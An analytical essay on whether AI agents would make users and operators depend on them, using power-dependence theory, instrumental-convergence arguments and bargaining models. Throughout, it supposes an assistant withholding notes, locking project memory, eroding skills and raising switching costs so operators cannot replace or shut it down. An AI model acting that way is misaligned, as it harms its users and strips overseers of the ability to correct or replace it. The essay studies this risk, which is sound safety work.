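# Would AI agents make others depend on them rather than acquire resources? Cost, competition and time horizons

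## What would it mean for an AI to cultivate dependence, and when is a strategy convergent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It can gain power over people and organisations by acquiring resources that it controls itself, such as money, computing power or access to other systems. It can also gain power by making others depend on it. According to one argument in AI safety, cultivating dependence costs less, attracts less notice and breaks fewer laws than acquiring resources, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to do it.

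Suppose a small company's only programmer asks a coding assistant for a module that handles card payments. The assistant can write the module, explain which parts are likely to break, and leave tests and notes that another programmer or assistant could use. Or it can deliver a module that runs just as well, leave no notes, and keep everything it has learned about the project in a memory that the company can't export. The company notices the difference only a year later, when the provider raises its price or the assistant asks for access to the customer database, and refusing would mean rebuilding the module from scratch.

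### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave a definition that fits this case closely. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and he sets that power equal to B's dependence on A:

Power of A over B = Dependence of B on A

B depends more on A when B cares more about what A helps it achieve, and less when the same thing is more available elsewhere. Emerson leaves how these two factors combine to empirical work, so the equation gives the direction of each effect but not its size. He does insist on counting the cost of using an alternative. An employee with other job openings depends less on the present employer, provided that taking one of them is easy. The company in the example has plenty of rival assistants to choose from, but it remains dependent because of the switching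 cost, which is the money, time, data and habit it would lose by moving.

Emerson treats power as a property of the relation between two parties, A and B. He leaves possessions such as wealth out of his general theory because their relevance varies between relations. A measure that counts only A's own options misses this kind of power, because it has the same value whether B has ten other suppliers or none.

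Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A asks for something B would rather refuse, so a company can depend heavily on an assistant for years without seeing any sign of that power. The power can also extend beyond the area where the dependence arose. Emerson gives the example of a person who is drawn into crime by someone they depend on for love and respect. A company that depends on an assistant for its code might likewise give way on customer records. Dependence is also usually mutual. The provider wants the company's subscription, so the relevant measure is the difference between the two dependences, which Emerson calls the power advantage. A provider with a million customers barely needs any one of them, although it does need them collectively. Emerson expects the weaker party to respond, for instance by finding other suppliers.

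### Kinds of dependence, and where the behaviour could come from

Much dependence on AI systems is harmless. Suppose a company could hire a second programmer or change assistants tomorrow, but does neither because its present assistant does the job best. This may be called earned dependence, because it arises only from better service and leaves the company's alternatives intact. An agent cultivates dependence when it acts so that others come to need it more, by weakening their alternatives or making it harder for them to leave. The missing notes and the memory that nobody can export are examples. The two cases differ in the company's outside option, meaning what it would get if it left, including what it could do for itself. The company may rely on the assistant equally heavily in both.

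Earned and cultivated dependence are harder to tell apart when the user loses a skill. A programmer who hands all debugging to an excellent assistant may lose the ability to debug. Doing the work herself was part of her outside option, so her alternatives are now worse, even though the assistant may have done nothing except answer well. This dependence is neither purely earned nor clearly cultivated. It becomes easier to call cultivated if the assistant could have helped her keep the skill with little inconvenience to her but avoided doing so.

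The lost skill also creates a different kind of dependence from the missing notes. Without the notes, the company needs this particular assistant, which is specific dependence, whereas a programmer who has lost the skill needs an assistant but can use any of them, which is general dependence. By Emerson's definition, general dependence gives a single provider rather little power, because users can get the same help elsewhere. It does weaken users' position relative to AI providers as a group, since they can no longer fall back on working by hand. But an agent that erodes its users' skills shares the resulting advantage with all its competitors, while one that locks up the project notes keeps it for itself. An agent seeking power for its own ends would therefore have more reason to lock up the notes.

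The definitions so far describe what the behaviour does to the user, but a system might behave this way for at least three reasons. The model may have goals of its own and may have worked out that they are served by a user who cannot leave, or who would lose too much by switching it off. The developer may have commercial aims. For example, a company might make project memory impossible to export because captive customers pay more, and the model merely runs as designed. Or the behaviour may come from selection, the keeping or copying of systems that score well. If a developer keeps the versions whose users come back most often, versions that leave users helpless may survive even if no engineer or model intended that.

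*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes external from internal optimisation. External optimisation refers to what training rewards, such as the time users spend on a website. Internal optimisation refers to whatever functions the model itself has learned to pursue in producing its responses. Training can reward return visits without giving the model any goal concerning return visits.

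Training can also instil such a goal by accident. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An assistant trained on return visits might similarly come to value its users' reliance. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from such cases, because many involve very simple systems, while the training of language models covers nearly all areas of human knowledge. That caution is fair for the model's goals, but it doesn't apply to the developer's aims or to selection. Finding that an assistant's users had become dependent would not by itself show which of these sources was responsible.

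### What instrumental convergence claims

The prediction that many different agents would cultivate dependence is modelled on an older claim about resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, restates the reasoning about resources. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore develop subgoals about resources, whatever its final goal.

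In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something worth having as a means to something else. It is convergent if attaining it would raise the agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

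Dependence is not among them, and two of Bostrom's qualifications affect whether we can simply add it. He warns that agents competing with others of similar power may not gain enough from further acquisition to justify it, and that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. He also holds that we can predict that agents will pursue convergent values, but not which specific actions they will take to attain them. Cultivating dependence looks like a specific way of gaining power, so the general thesis could be entirely correct without favouring dependence over theft, trade or patient saving.

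Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the thesis precise enough to test. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. Each branch gives it access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and a larger set means more power. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, can produce any pattern of utilities, and almost surely makes the agent care about something.

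He then separates three strengths of convergence. Suppose that an agent of this kind must choose between two branches, one of which ranks above the other by some measure of power:

- The measure is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher branch.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent takes the higher branch with probability 1.

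If one branch offers every lottery available on the other and some additional ones, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the additional lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent chooses that branch with probability 1. Tarsney tentatively suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power come close to extending the set this way.

Few real choices look like that, because each course of action usually closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney proves that situations can't be completely ranked by power in such a way that a randomly drawn agent always tends towards the higher-ranked one. In the four-outcome version of his proof, the agent chooses between two branches. On one, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving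 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent's tastes | Expected utility from striking one out | Expected utility from raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes perfect, one worthless | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome perfect, three worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Neither branch counts as more powerful until we know something about the choosing agent's goals, and a prediction that depends on those goals no longer rests on convergence alone.

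Tarsney thinks the thesis keeps most of its predictive force for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt almost anyone. It may predict relatively little in a world of many actors who hold one another in check, and an assistant competing for customers is in that kind of world. He also leaves open when agents have reason to disempower others, since power need not come at anyone's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are each so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Cultivating dependence by weakening someone's alternatives does come at that person's expense, so it falls under the question he leaves open and his positive results do not cover it.

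### From "power would help" to "agents will pursue it"

Thorstad's main objection is to an inference inside Bostrom's definition. It moves from the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many goals, which he calls Goal Realization, to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things, which he calls Goal Pursuit. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest for one.

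The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point about costs in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and might fail anyway. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on its costs, its risks and the alternatives, and for some goals the pursuit is plainly a mistake. If an agent's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk, and so would stopping to make that person depend on the agent.

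Formal theorems have not closed the gap between usefulness and pursuit. Thorstad examines the best known, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions that the agent might have. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count; the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, the theorem is that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of reassigning rewards to states. The formula measures power by A's own options. Other parties enter it only as part of the environment, and it has no term for their alternatives.

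Thorstad objects that we cannot infer how a given agent will behave from facts about reassigned rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one, and adding more crimes to the list of things he might have done does not make this more likely. By the same reasoning, it does not follow that an assistant trained to make programmers more capable could easily have become one that traps them. The objection is much weaker if training rewards reliance, but a prediction about the assistant would then depend on knowledge of its training and little on convergence.

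### The argument and the replies to it

Put as a series of premises, the argument for dependence runs as follows, with the main reply after each.

1. Dependence yields power. Those who need an agent will make concessions to it, and will think twice before switching it off. The reply points to rival providers and the freedom to leave: a user with a good alternative concedes little. There is also a doubt about who gains. Where a company cannot work without an assistant, the developer usually sets the price and the terms, and the model gains only if it can press demands of its own or if its users' need keeps it running.

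2. Cultivating dependence costs less than acquiring resources. The agent is already providing a service and needs no capital to begin. Critics answer that it must keep the service good for as long as the dependence is to last, and that undermining alternatives can cost more than it brings in. Gallow supplies a more basic objection. A cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls a strategy cheap for agents in general has already assumed something about their desires. For an agent that values its user's competence, eroding that competence is expensive.

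3. Others notice it less. A theft sets off alarms, whereas missing notes look like haste. Against this, users compare products and talk to one another, and a provider with a name for trapping its customers may lose the next ones.

4. It is more lawful. An assistant that fails to teach breaks no obvious law, and one that empties a bank account does. But the comparison picks the worst form of resource acquisition. Agents can also earn money honestly, and competition law restricts some ways of shutting out rivals.

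5. Agents can plan for it. The gains arrive late, after the user's alternatives have decayed, so the agent's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the consequences lie that its objective counts, must reach that far. The reply is that training usually does not reward such patience. It adds up reward over an episode, a limited stretch of interaction, and an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to invest in the next year. Turner and colleagues attach a similar condition to their own conjecture that optimal agents accumulate resources: they state it for γ close to 1, where distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

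The conclusion is that agents with a wide range of final goals will cultivate dependence. Thorstad's objection applies to this last step, and it would hold even if every premise were true. Cultivating dependence quietly and lawfully reduces the risk of punishment, but that risk was never his reason for refusing to rob the bank. Still, the gap between the premises and the conclusion is narrower here than in the cases he has in mind. His chief target is the claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples. Leaving out the notes is more like that than like robbing a bank. An agent with fairly decent values could do it anyway, especially if its instructions asked only for working code.

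How much the argument has to prove depends on how one reads its conclusion. On a weak reading, cultivating dependence would help agents with many different goals in many situations, and some of them would use it among other means. (Tarsney uses "weak" in a different sense, which concerns the odds in a single choice.) For the weak reading to hold, dependence must give some power to agents that look far enough ahead, and that power must be worth more than what they give up to get it. Dependence doesn't have to take fewer resources, attract less notice or be more lawful than the alternatives.

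On a strong reading, agents that could either cultivate dependence or acquire resources would usually choose dependence. This reading requires comparing the two strategies overall, because an advantage in secrecy could be outweighed by a higher cost. The strategies also support each other, since captive customers bring in money, and money buys the computing power that keeps a service ahead of its rivals. An agent would therefore seldom have to choose one strategy over the other, and would instead decide where to spend its next hour or dollar.

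Tarsney's result makes the strong reading even harder to defend. Money is useful for almost any goal. A hospital's dependence on an AI system is useful only for goals that the hospital can advance or obstruct, though for those it may achieve things that money can't buy. Neither option clearly makes possible everything the other does, and in such cases it may be impossible to tell which one an agent would prefer without knowing its goals. An agent that wants to keep running for years inside one institution has good reason to make itself hard to replace there, while an agent that wants to build something on the other side of the world would probably rather have the money.

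## When does weakening someone's alternatives pay as well as strengthening one's own?

Emerson's definition does not specify how much power A gains when B's alternatives get worse, or whether A would do better to improve its own. Economists treat this as a bargaining problem, in which two parties can produce something together, either can refuse, and they have to agree on how to divide it.

Let V be the total value that A and B can produce together. Without a deal, A gets value a and B gets value b. In the running example, A is the coding assistant and B is the company. Suppose for now that the assistant bargains for itself, and that we can measure whatever it wants from the company, such as wider access or a longer run, on the same scale as the company's profit.

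### The Nash split

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will settle on the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, where a party's gain is what it gets beyond its outside option. He assumed that both are rational, know their own desires accurately and bargain equally well. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out, such a theory forecasts which agreement people will reach and has little bearing on which agreement would be just. If A receives x, B receives V − x, and the product is

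(x − a)(V − x − b)

Moving a little value from B to A raises the first factor by exactly as much as it lowers the second. The product is therefore largest where the two factors are equal, which gives

x = (V + a − b)/2

Each party gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, V − a − b. With V = 100, a = 10 and b = 40, the surplus is 50, so A gets 35 and B gets 65.

Suppose A can now lower b by 20, for instance by leaving no notes. A's share rises to (100 + 10 − 20)/2 = 45. If A instead raises its own option by 20, perhaps by finding another customer, its share also rises to (100 + 30 − 40)/2 = 45. Each point of change in either option adds half a point to A's share, so in this model A's choice between the two depends only on their costs.

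A could also do better work. If that raises V from 100 to 120, A again gets 45, but B gets 75 instead of 55. This is earned dependence, since b is still 40. An agent that cares only about its own share has no reason here to prefer sabotage to good service, unless sabotage is easier.

The first two strategies are equally good for A only if the parties are sure to reach a deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the talks fail and each side is left with its outside option. Raising a to 30 then gives A an expected 43.5, while lowering b to 20 gives it 41.5, because if the talks fail, A gets 30 in the first case and only its original 10 in the second.

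### The outside option principle

Economists often put outside options into Nash's formula in this way. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call this naive in *An outside option experiment*. Suppose the company threatens to leave for an alternative worth 40 unless it gets 65. If the company can expect 50 from continuing the talks, it would do worse by leaving, so the assistant can ignore the threat.

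The figure of 50 comes from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and a deal loses value for both with each round of delay. Each side offers the other just enough that it would gain nothing by refusing and waiting a round. The side that goes first gets about 52.6 out of 100 if the loss is 10% per round, and about 50.3 if it is 1%. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, and equally patient sides get 50 each.

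If the company's alternative is worth 70, the company really would leave if offered less. The assistant must then give it 70, but has no reason to give it more, and keeps 30 for itself. This is the outside option principle: an outside option affects the deal only if it is better than what its owner would get by bargaining without it, in which case the owner gets exactly the option's value. The table compares the principle with the Nash split for equally patient parties, starting from V = 100 and a = 10.

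| What A changes | A's share, Nash split | A's share, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers b from 40 to 20 | 35 → 45 | 50 → 50 |
| Lowers b from 70 to 50 | 20 → 30 | 30 → 50 |
| Raises a from 10 to 30, with b = 40 | 35 → 45 | 50 → 50 |
| Raises a from 10 to 30, with b = 70 | 20 → 30 | 30 → 30 |
| Raises V from 100 to 120, with b = 40 | 35 → 45 | 50 → 60 |
| Raises V from 100 to 120, with b = 70 | 20 → 30 | 30 → 50 |

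With the Nash split, every change gains A 10 points. Under the outside option principle, weakening B's alternative gains A nothing when that alternative is too poor for B to use, but gains A one point for each point it loses above 50. Strengthening A's own alternative gains nothing in either case, because it never becomes worth more than 50. Sabotage is therefore the better of the two strategies when B has an excellent alternative, though destroying that alternative gains A no more than cutting it from 70 to 50. Better service benefits A whether or not B has a good alternative.

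Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the two predictions with the deals that people struck in an experiment. For example, if one player has an outside option worth 40 out of 100 and the other has none, Nash's formula, with the outside options put in, gives the first player 70, while the strategic analysis gives 50. In the experiment, the strategic prediction did well compared with Nash's formula. This is evidence against the general claim that weakening someone's alternatives always benefits whoever does it.

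### Which fallback counts

Nash's formula is still useful under this principle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two versions of the game with alternating offers. In one, the parties want to agree because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes slight, provided the formula uses the right fallback.

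In their survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways of failing to agree. A party may walk out and take its best alternative, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may drag on. Under the outside option principle, the value of walking out sets a minimum on what a party will accept, which often makes no difference to the deal. The parties' incomes while the talks drag on, such as what workers and employer each receive during a strike, enter the formula directly.

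Suppose the assistant does only minimal work until it gets the access it wants. Any change in how much the company's own programmers can get done in the meantime changes the split, while a contract with another provider only sets a minimum for the company's share. The loss of skills is therefore more useful to the agent than it first appeared. A programmer who has forgotten how to debug could get the same help from any assistant, but she can't keep the work going during a dispute with the current one.

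A party's fallback, meaning what it would have if an outside event ended the talks, counts only in part. The formula multiplies it by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which such events happen and ρ is the party's discount rate, meaning how fast delay reduces the value of a deal for it. When the two rates are equal, a fallback worth 40 counts as 20. When λ is much larger than ρ, the fallback counts almost in full, and the worked example with a = 10 and b = 40 is close to right.

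The split also depends on how patient each side is. When the rounds are short, the assistant's share of the 100 is the company's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. If the company's rate is three times the assistant's, the assistant gets 75 and the company 25. The company's alternative then affects the split only if it is worth more than 25, rather than 50 as when both are equally patient. Cutting that alternative from 40 to 20 now raises the assistant's share from 60 to 75, whereas it made no difference between equally patient parties. An agent that loses little by waiting can therefore gain from weakening even the ordinary alternatives of a company with a deadline.

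These results are sensitive to the details of the model. In the model behind the principle, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, the game has several equilibria, and in some of them a threat to leave is credible. Binmore and colleagues also find it worrying that the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

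Improving one's own alternatives can even leave one worse off. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. Buyers with a low valuation can show it by responding slowly, but they are less able to do this if the seller can break off and sell on the open market. Buyers with a high valuation then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

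In Nash's 1953 version, the parties choose their own fallbacks by first committing to what they will do if the talks fail. Since A's share depends on a − b, A would lower its own fallback by 5 to lower B's by 20. With a = 5 and b = 20, A's share rises from 35 to 42.5. This works only if the commitment is binding, and Binmore and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling on how hard such commitments are to make. An assistant that threatens to delete the project notes faces this difficulty, but one that never wrote them has no threat to carry out, because the company is already worse off before the bargaining starts.

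### What happened when people bargained in networks

Sociologists have tested Emerson's idea on people who could trade only with certain partners. *Social Exchange Networks*, by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, reviews these experiments. The standard design comes from Karen Cook and colleagues (1983), who used a network of five positions. The experimenter randomly assigns each person a position, which they keep throughout. Connected people exchange offers on how to divide a fixed amount, and a pair that doesn't agree before time runs out gets nothing. In most of these experiments, a person can close only one deal per round, so dealing with one partner means giving up the others.

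Cook and Emerson (1978) varied what the alternatives were worth and kept their number the same. In their balanced networks, everyone had the same number of partners and all deals were equally valuable. In their unbalanced networks, people at the edge had just as many partners, but their deals with one another were worth less than deals with the person at the centre. The earnings gap between the centre and the edge shrank to a very low level in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. The company without project notes is in much the same position as someone at the edge.

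In a network, a person's outside option depends on what other people are earning. Cook and her colleagues built this into what they called equi-dependence theory, in which a pair settles at the point where each depends equally on the other. Take four people in a line, A–B–C–D, where each connected pair can divide 100, and suppose that A deals with B and C with D. By symmetry B and C both get some amount y. B could lure C away by matching y, which would leave B with 100 − y, while A has nobody else. Nash's formula then gives

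y = (100 + (100 − y) − 0)/2

so B and C get about 67 each, and A and D get about 33. If A could cut the link between B and C, the remaining pairs would split evenly and A would gain about 17, even though B never used that link.

On the outside option principle, A would gain nothing. If everyone begins with 50, B could keep no more than 50 after luring C away, so B's link to C already makes no difference. Rong and Tang (2026) reach the same result differently in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*. They use Nash's formula but count only credible outside options, meaning what each party would get in a stable outcome of the market that remains once the pair has parted. Without A, both B and D would need C, and they would bid against each other until C kept the whole 100. B's threat to leave is therefore worth nothing, and A and B split evenly. If that is right,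 an agent gains nothing by attacking an alternative that would become worthless as soon as the other party tried to use it.

The experiments support the direction of the effect better than they support any formula for its size. Yamagishi and Cook (1993) found that people in strong positions earned more than people in weak ones, as equi-dependence theory predicts. But when Willer and Emanuelson (2008) compared ten theories of exchange in networks, equi-dependence theory ranked ninth.

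People also tend to take less than their position would allow. Cook and colleagues restricted what their players knew to limit the influence of the players' preference for fair shares on the results. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn their fallbacks instead of receiving them. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal. People still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

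How people trade also matters. In negotiated exchange they agree on binding terms, while in reciprocal exchange each does the other a favour without knowing what will come back. The experiment in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* partly supported the prediction that people with better alternatives would press their advantage less when exchange is reciprocal. The working relationship between a programmer and an assistant is often closer to reciprocal exchange, since the assistant does good work and the programmer gradually lets it do more. *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* found in an experiment that a shared group identity reduced how much people at the centre of a network exploited those at the edge.

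AI agents may not share this restraint. An agent indifferent to fairness might use its position more fully than these players did. But the company's managers would still care about fairness, and might turn down a lopsided deal even if refusing left the company worse off. People in weak positions can also join forces. Cook and Gillmore (1984) let the two weaker players in a three-person network form a coalition against the stronger one. Many did, especially in more unequal networks, and the coalition and the strong player then split the profits almost evenly. An agent that pushes its users too far might likewise give them a reason to bargain together.

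### An AI that its operator can replace or switch off

Operators usually decide whether to keep an AI system, replace it or switch it off, rather than bargain with it. Suppose a well-behaved agent is worth 100 to its operator, and a replacement would be worth 80 after switching costs. If the agent starts pursuing its own aims and its value to the operator falls by 15, the operator still does better to keep it, because 85 is more than 80. The agent's misconduct can reduce its value by up to 20 before replacing it becomes the better choice. If the missing notes raise switching costs by another 20, the replacement is worth only 60 and that margin grows to 40.

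Here every point taken off the replacement's value gives the agent a full point of room, and there is no longer a threshold at 50. This is because the agent in effect makes a final offer by choosing how to behave, and the operator can only accept that behavior or replace the agent. The operator can recover much of this advantage by committing in advance, for example to a rule that it will remove any system caught exceeding its permissions, however much it loses by doing so. Without such a rule, the threat to replace the agent is a bluff whenever replacement would leave the operator worse off than the misconduct does.

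The agent's own outside option is usually poor. If it still wants something done, being switched off leaves it with little or nothing unless its successor happens to want the same thing. To improve that option, it would need money, computing power or a copy of itself beyond the operator's reach, which means acquiring resources. Under the outside option principle, a small hidden reserve would be useful after a shutdown but would not improve the agent's terms with the operator. Weakening the operator's alternatives improves those terms more directly, especially when the operator has a good replacement. An agent that is easy to replace has little power, but it gains the most from each point it takes off the replacement's value.

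The more an agent can do alone, the less it gains from making others depend on it. Suppose A can get 90 of a possible 100 without B, and B can get 40 without A. These add up to more than 100, so there is nothing to bargain over. If A cuts b by 35, to 5, the Nash split gives A 92.5, a gain of only 2.5. Under the outside option principle, A gains nothing, because it still gets the 90 it could get alone. An agent with the near-absolute power Tarsney has in mind would have little use for this strategy.

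The dependent party must also be able to give the agent something it needs, such as permission to run code, access to a database, or being left switched on. Many AI agents today need all of these, because they run on other people's computers with permissions that other people set. But a programmer who can no longer debug without the assistant may have no say over the customer database, in which case her dependence does not help the agent get access to it. An agent also gains nothing from dependence if it wants only to finish its present task and already has everything the task requires, however much the company would miss it afterwards.

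## Is making others dependent cheaper than acquiring resources?

The bargaining models show what an agent gains when the other side's alternative gets worse or its own gets better, but not what either change costs. The second premise of the argument for dependence is that weakening the other side's alternative costs less than improving one's own. Economists have debated a similar claim since the early 1980s, with firms in place of AI systems and competitors in place of users.

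### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can drive out a competitor by selling below cost until the competitor gives up, which economists call predatory pricing. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with making the competitor's operations more expensive. A large firm that sells below cost loses money faster than its smaller victim and gives up profit now for uncertain profit later, so the victim may doubt that it will keep going. A competitor whose costs have risen soon produces less, so the firm can raise its price or sell more straight away, even if the competitor never leaves the market. The threat to raise a competitor's costs is credible because the firm sacrifices nothing by carrying it out, and the firm can often make the damage irreversible. The paper's example of a cheap method is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the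 firm behind it.

The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm's residual demand is what buyers still want at each price after the small firms have sold their output. A strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's original output, it raises the price on the residual demand curve by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

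Suppose buyers want 120 − p units at a price of p, the small firms supply p − 20, and the dominant firm can make any amount at 20 per unit. The dominant firm maximizes its profit by selling 50 units at 45, which earns it 1,250. A new standard then adds 10 to the small firms' cost per unit and 1 to the dominant firm's. The small firms now supply only p − 30, so the dominant firm can sell its 50 units at 50. Its price has risen by 5 and its cost by 1, so its profit rises to 1,450. To drive the small firms out by price instead, it would have had to charge 20 and earn nothing for as long as it kept the price there.

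*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), the working paper for a 1987 article, extended the model. The condition is easier to meet when the strategy has a large effect on the small firms' supply and a small effect on the firm's own costs, and when neither buyers nor small firms respond much to price. The firm gains nothing if the slightest price rise would drive away all buyers. The small firms' profits can even rise, because they also sell at the higher price. The paper lists adopting incompatible technologies as one method, which is similar to keeping a project memory that no other assistant can read.

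Critics replied that the victims would respond. In *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, the economist Donald Boudreaux (1990) considers a firm that pays its suppliers $50 for every unit they don't sell to its rivals. A rival can offer $51 for the opposite promise, the firm can answer with $52, and the bidding can continue until the suppliers have all the gains. The suppliers also have good reason to tell the rivals about the firm's offer. The antitrust scholars Krattenmaker and Salop had argued that the firm would win the bidding, because a monopoly is worth more to it than the rivals stand to lose, and consumers are too scattered to help the rivals pay. Boudreaux answers that this assumes the firm already controls the supply. For example, if several growers sell oranges to several juice makers, no single bid captures the whole crop.

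Krattenmaker and Salop require that the conduct raise competitors' costs significantly and that the higher costs then allow the firm to raise its prices. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, accept the theory as valid but call its practical uses "extremely limited", and they found that the facts of two well-known cases did not fit it. Majure and Sfekas (2025), in *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis?*, still describe models of raising rivals' costs as standard tools for judging mergers between firms at different stages of a supply chain. They also suggest that too much attention to the models' details may be one reason US agencies have lost a series of cases against such mergers.

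The bidding argument is convincing for oranges, which rivals can also buy, but less convincing for a product standard or an incompatible file format, because these aren't auctioned.

### When the weakened party is a customer

In Salop and Scheffman's model, a firm harms competitors whose exit would benefit it, whereas an agent that cultivates dependence harms the party it works for, although some methods harm its competitors too. If the coding assistant leaves no notes on the payment module, any other assistant has to work out how the module functions before it can take over, which raises rivals' costs of serving this one company. Skipping the notes also saves the assistant some work, so its own costs fall slightly. Salop and Scheffman's condition is then easy to meet, as long as the company doesn't object to the missing notes.

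Here, too, the victims can respond. A rival provider could offer to document the code for free to win the company's business, or the company could pay a contractor to do it. If documenting the code costs 20, the missing notes can't cost the company more than 20. The tactic takes little effort for its effect because the assistant could have written the notes in a minute while it still had the whole design in its context, whereas an outsider may need weeks to reconstruct it.

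A programmer's lost skill doesn't fit the theory in this way. It doesn't raise rivals' costs, because any other assistant can serve her just as easily. The agent can benefit only by getting better terms from the company itself. The customer's consent also matters more than a rival's does. Boudreaux argues that a tactic against rivals succeeds only if consumers feel they have benefited, because otherwise they ignore it and buy elsewhere. A standard can exclude a rival without its consent, but a company has to keep accepting the assistant's work, so the agent must keep spending resources on good service for as long as it wants the dependence to last.

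### Skill loss as a by-product of ordinary help

If users lose their skills simply because an assistant answers their questions, an agent can weaken their alternatives without doing anything extra. Several recent experiments have looked for this loss of skill.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI assistance affects what programmers learn. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program handles several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it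 averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group finished coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Results varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task, so it is weak evidence of what people knew a month later.

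The engineers in this trial failed to learn a new skill, whereas the programmer in the running example loses one she already had. A 2026 review, *When AI performs, what remains?*, calls the first never-skilling and the second deskilling. Both can weaken a company's outside option. If its junior programmers never learn to debug, the company will eventually have nobody who can.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

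| Task, and number of people analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who got their answers from the AI. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a pretest instead. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the harm occurred among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for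 hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

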